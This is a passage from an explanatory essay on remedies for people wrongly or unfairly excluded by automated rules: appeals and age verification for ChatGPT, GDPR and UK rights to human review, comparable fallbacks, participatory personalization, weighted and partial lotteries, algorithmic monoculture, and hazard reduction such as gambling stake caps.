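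The appeal also only establishes whether the user is an adult. It doesn't help a mature 17-year-old, who is an exception in the other sense, because the rule suits her badly even though it classifies her age correctly.

Even the simpler check has drawn complaints about privacy. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* called the measures invasive when OpenAI announced them. TechRadar reports that many adults objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake. This objection is fair, because users have to give up personal information to fix the company's error.

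In February 2026, researchers found almost 2,500 files of Persona's software open to the public on a server authorised for US government use. The files described 269 checks, including facial recognition against watchlists, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. Gioino (2026) adds that the software could also screen people against lists of politically exposed persons, and that OpenAI was still using Persona. Persona replied that the exposed domain had never held customer data. The incident shows that Persona's software can do much more than check ages and that someone was careless with its code, but it is not evidence that anyone leaked ChatGPT users' selfies or compared them with a watchlist.

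OpenAI argues that protecting teenagers is worth some loss of adults' privacy. 404 Media reported that Altman did not expect everyone to agree but thought the company should explain its reasons. OpenAI can also point out that most people who refuse to verify can keep using the teenage version, although it sends some users a notice that requires verification and may set a deadline. It also asks fewer people for documents by guessing ages first. If its software flagged 45,000 of 900,000 adults, the other 855,000 would not have to show their faces.

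This defence is persuasive for an adult who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, but weaker for someone writing a novel about suicide, who must choose between her privacy and help with the book. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by letting a bank or phone company that already knows her age confirm only that she is over 18.

### Rights to reasons and human review

European and British law sometimes requires companies to offer an appeal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person explain their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

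The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after an automated credit check kept a woman from getting a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that produced her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it had held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, once the rules for those systems take effect.

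Britain's rules are now more permissive than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets companies automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. As with the EU rule, these duties do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

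Cen and Raghavan suggest using the GDPR's idea of significant effects to decide when a possible harm is serious enough for their right to apply. Refusing someone credit online would usually qualify. Moving an adult to ChatGPT for Teens probably would not, since she keeps most of the service and can leave. The GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected may help her more, because she can prove her age, whereas a borrower cannot correct a prediction about next year in the same way.

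These rights give people a second decision and some idea of what to argue, but they don't guarantee a better result. The reviewer may agree with the software. When a model abstains and a loan officer decides, the applicant has already had a human decision, even if she waited six weeks for it. Someone who never saw a job advert has no decision to contest.

### A fallback of comparable value

Most excluded people will never win an appeal, either because the rule describes them correctly or because they don't want to hand over the evidence. For them, the fallback matters most. A fallback is comparable to the original service if it lets them do what they came to do about as well and about as soon.

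A lender can test whether its staff review is a fair substitute for its model by comparing applicants who are equally likely to repay. Suppose the model approves 80 percent of them within a minute, while staff take three weeks to review those the model cannot score and approve 60 percent. The staff review then refuses good applicants at twice the rate, and the delay may cause some of those it approves to lose the house they wanted to buy. If improving the review means spending 45 minutes on each of 5,000 applications, it will take 3,750 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Paying for that would be a serious expense for a small credit union, though a modest one for a bank.

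Whether a fallback offers comparable value also depends on the user. ChatGPT for Teens is close to the adult service for someone revising algebra, but much less so for someone who wants to write violent fiction. A company that reports only average satisfaction with a fallback may therefore overlook the people who lose most.

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, offer a more exact standard for one kind of excluded person, someone who prefers not to disclose a trait such as age, sex or HIV status. In their participatory systems, people choose whether to disclose it after seeing how much more accurate their prediction would become. Let h₀ be the best generic model, which never uses the trait, and let R_g be the error rate for group g. For people who disclose nothing, the system f must satisfy:

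R_g(f, nothing disclosed) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

Someone who keeps her sex private therefore gets predictions at least as good as if the designers had never collected that information from anyone. The other condition protects people who do disclose, because the system should ask for an extra fact only if it reduces the expected error for people like them.

Without these conditions, giving more information can make a prediction worse. Joren and colleagues illustrate this with 101 imaginary people:

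| Group | People | Errors if everyone discloses age and sex | Errors if nobody does | Errors if each group chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 24 | 50 | 0 |

Requiring everyone to disclose cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 remaining errors affect older women who would have been better off not disclosing. A designer who looked only at the total would still approve the requirement. Younger men get the same result whether or not they disclose, so there is no reason to ask them.

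Joren and colleagues tested their participatory systems on six sets of medical records. In one, the system predicted deaths in intensive care and could request patients' HIV status and age. It showed HIV-positive patients over 30 that giving their age would cut the error rate by an estimated 21.5 percentage points. Younger HIV-positive patients would have gained nothing, so the system did not request their age. Across the six datasets, participatory systems were more accurate overall than ordinary personalised models and requested less personal information.

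Most of that improvement in accuracy came from better models rather than from giving people a choice. On records of sleep apnoea, an ordinary personalised model was wrong 29.1 percent of the time. Letting people opt out reduced this to 28.9 percent, and using several models suited to different groups reduced it to 24.1 percent. The right to refuse still matters to people who value their privacy, but a hospital could get much of the improvement without offering it.

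Joren and colleagues also warn against guessing a trait that someone has declined to give. On one set of heart records, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by as much as 4.6 percentage points. OpenAI does something similar when it predicts the age of a user who has already stated it, but a 15-year-old who wants the adult chatbot has a strong reason to lie. Patients usually want accurate predictions and gain nothing by lying. Participatory systems depend on honest answers, so they are a poor remedy for age limits. They also need enough data on each combination of traits to estimate how much disclosure helps, so they may have little to offer the smallest groups. Nobody has yet tested how well people understand the choice, since the experiments used existing records.

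### Lotteries for scarce places

When there are too few places for an appeal or fallback to help everyone, a designer can decide how to share out the exclusions. *A Lottery Model for Center-type Problems With Outliers* (Harris, Pensyl and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a standard mathematical problem about where to put a limited number of facilities. The planner has to serve a certain share of people within the shortest possible distance, and may ignore the rest as outliers. If the planner always uses the best solution, the same remote people may be left out every time.

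Suppose ten villages form five pairs that are far from each other, and a health service has four mobile clinics, each able to serve one pair. A fixed plan serves eight villages and always leaves out the same two. Harris and colleagues propose publishing a list of plans and choosing one at random, so that each village has a guaranteed chance of a clinic. In this example, five plans are possible, each leaving out a different pair. Choosing evenly among them gives every village an 80 percent chance and still serves eight. For larger problems, their algorithm comes as close as the planner likes to the promised chances and the required number of people served, if the planner accepts up to twice the shortest possible distance.

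The advantage grows with repetition. With places for 80 percent of people in each of ten rounds, a fixed rule leaves out the same 20 percent every time. With independent draws, the chance that a given person misses all ten rounds is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

If a separate lottery leaves out 20 percent of people in each of ten rounds, a person's chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million. The lottery doesn't create any more places, so the average person still misses two rounds. Only about 11 percent of people get a place every time, compared with 80 percent under a fixed rule that always excludes the same people. If the planner knows in advance that there will be ten equally useful rounds, a rota is even better, because everyone can miss exactly two.

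Someone still has to set each person's chance of being served. Harris and colleagues mention letting people pay for a better chance, which might suit a delivery company but would defeat the purpose of a lottery for medical care. An alternative is to serve everyone and accept that some will travel further. *Revisiting Priority k-Center* (2021) describes a standard for doing this. If there are ten clinics for 1,000 people, nobody should have to travel further than the distance that covers her 100 nearest neighbours. People in remote areas would still make longer journeys, but the planner could not exclude them.

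### When some people have stronger claims

An even lottery seems wrong when some people need or deserve the place more. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, answer this objection with a theory by the philosopher John Broome. In Broome's view, someone who needs a kidney has a claim to it, and she keeps that claim even if another patient's is slightly stronger. Giving her a chance partly satisfies the claim even if she loses. People with stronger claims should get better chances, but weaker claims should still count.

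Suppose one kidney could go to a patient with a 51 percent chance of surviving or to one with a 49 percent chance. If the hospital always chooses the higher figure, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney because of a two-point difference that may be smaller than the model's error. A lottery weighted by the two figures would give the first patient a 51 percent chance of the kidney and the second a 49 percent chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery would be very unfair if the patients' claims were extremely unequal. If their survival chances were 99 and 1 percent, the second patient would still win once in a hundred draws.

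A weighted lottery lowers the expected survival rate by the same amount in both cases, about one percentage point. When the two chances add up to 100 percent, the loss is the smaller chance multiplied by the difference between them, which is 0.49 × 0.02 in the close case and 0.01 × 0.98 in the unequal one. Hooker's objection therefore concerns the patient who had an excellent chance and lost it to someone with almost none, and a hospital cannot answer it by pointing out that the average loss is small.

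Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 250 places on a training course. The 125 with the strongest claims get places outright. The next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 places, and the other 625 applicants get nothing. In simulations, a design like this reduced the expected benefit by about 2 percent. When at least three organisations used it, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20 percent.

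The researchers also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right only 63.3 percent of the time, and a partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. In a more targeted version, the researchers trained 11 models, each on half of the training data. People got help if all 11 models placed them in the top quarter, and entered a lottery if only some did. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. The original result for people in that lottery had depended heavily on which records the model happened to learn from, so the lottery took away very little real certainty.

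A lottery cannot correct a biased measure of need. If the software underrates people from poor districts, a weighted lottery will give them lower odds, but that is still better than a cut-off, which gives the 625 people below it no chance. If every course uses the same ranking, those people will be excluded each time.

### Why a lottery does not suit danger

A lottery is fair when someone has to miss out and several people have a good claim. Neither condition holds when a company excludes people because of danger. Suppose a chatbot's full service has an average value of v for a group once the expected harm is subtracted. If the company admits each member with probability q, the average result is:

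q × v

The best value of q is 0 if v is negative and 1 if v is positive, so admitting half the group at random is never the best choice. When v is −1, it halves the harm by exposing half as many people, but admitting nobody would avoid all of it. Random admission can still be useful for a limited time as an experiment to find out what v is.

Someone who wants to attack a power grid has no claim to the tools for doing it, so a company does not wrong him by giving him no chance of getting them. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, since a defendant's guilt does not depend on how she compares with other defendants. But a company might have 500 qualified and trustworthy applicants for its hacking tools and enough staff to supervise only 100. It could then use safety checks to decide who enters a lottery for the 100 places.

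### When every system rejects the same person

Jain and colleagues take up an earlier argument by Creel and Deborah Hellman. When one employer rejects people for an arbitrary reason, the arbitrariness alone may not wrong them, because they can apply elsewhere. But if thousands of employers use software with the same flaw, the same arbitrary reason can keep an applicant out of a whole line of work. This can happen even if the software treats men and women, or different races, equally on average.

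The numbers depend on how similar the systems are. Suppose 100,000 people apply to five companies, each of which excludes 10 percent of them. If all five use the same rule, 10 percent of people are rejected everywhere. If the companies err independently, the share is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent:

| Result for 100,000 people | Same rule | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all five companies | 10,000 | 1 |
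| Rejected by at least one | 10,000 | about 41,000 |
| Total rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

When companies decide independently, the same number of rejections is spread over four times as many people, most of whom can still choose from four other companies. Real systems fall between independent and identical decisions. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 use the same hiring vendor, HireVue, according to a figure cited by Jain and colleagues, though each company may adapt the software. Switching vendors may not help much if the vendors all train their software on similar data. If half of each company's exclusions came from a shared credit file, about 5 percent of people would still be rejected by all five companies.

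Rejections can also produce more rejections. Cen and Raghavan describe a welfare algorithm that wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters. Because the agency never pays them, it collects no evidence that they would have been honest, and later models are trained on data with the same gap.

Companies could choose at random among several equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Another remedy is to return more decisions to people. Cen and Raghavan note that human employers tend to make more varied mistakes than a single program, so an applicant rejected by one employer may be accepted by another. Jain and colleagues are less hopeful, because shared prejudices can lead many employers to reject the same people. A lottery can at least guarantee everyone in it a known chance of being selected.

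But variety is a bad idea when the exclusion is justified. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of passing each of five independent identity checks, he has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least one, and one may be all he needs. A gambler who registers with GAMSTOP wants every licensed company to refuse him. For people wrongly excluded by such a system, the better remedy is a correction that other companies also accept. An adult whose face the software always classifies as too young should be able to prove her age once and have other companies accept that proof, instead of sending a selfie to each.

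### Removing the hazard

All these remedies leave the original danger in place. Sometimes a company or government can reduce it for everyone, so that nobody needs to be excluded or profiled. In April 2019, Britain cut the maximum stake on a type of betting-shop machine from £100 to £2. These machines allow a bet every 20 seconds, so the most a player could stake in an hour fell from £18,000 to £360. People with a gambling addiction can still lose money they need, but far more slowly, and the shop does not have to work out which customers are addicted.

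The limit also restricts people who could afford larger bets and enjoyed them. Britain later capped stakes on online slot games too, at £5 for most adults and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. A 20-year-old can still play under the lower cap, so it restricts her much less than a ban would. If the age check fails, the £5 cap still protects her.

The hazard is harder to remove when the useful feature is also the dangerous one, as with AI models that find security flaws. Companies can instead repair the software that attackers would target, and admit more users as the possible damage shrinks. That takes time, and old hospital equipment may never be repaired. Excluding some users may be the best protection until the repairs are made, but companies should set a date to review the exclusion.

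### Losses that stay lost

Many remedies come too late to restore what someone lost. An employer can invite a rejected applicant to apply again, but it can't give her the job without dismissing the person who now has it. A teenager gets access to the full chatbot at 18, which is too late for the story she wanted to write at 16. Money can make up for lost wages more easily than for lost experience, and the payments are often small. If iTutorGroup's $365,000 settlement were divided equally among the more than 200 applicants it covered, each would receive less than $1,825.

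Better records would at least help companies find the people they owe something to. A firm that records the date, rule and reason for each exclusion can contact everyone affected when it discovers an error. But a platform may have no such record of the people it never showed an advert to.

Some people also change their lives to satisfy a rule. The Supreme Court's ruling against Johnson Controls came too late for Mary Craig, who had already had herself sterilised to keep her job.
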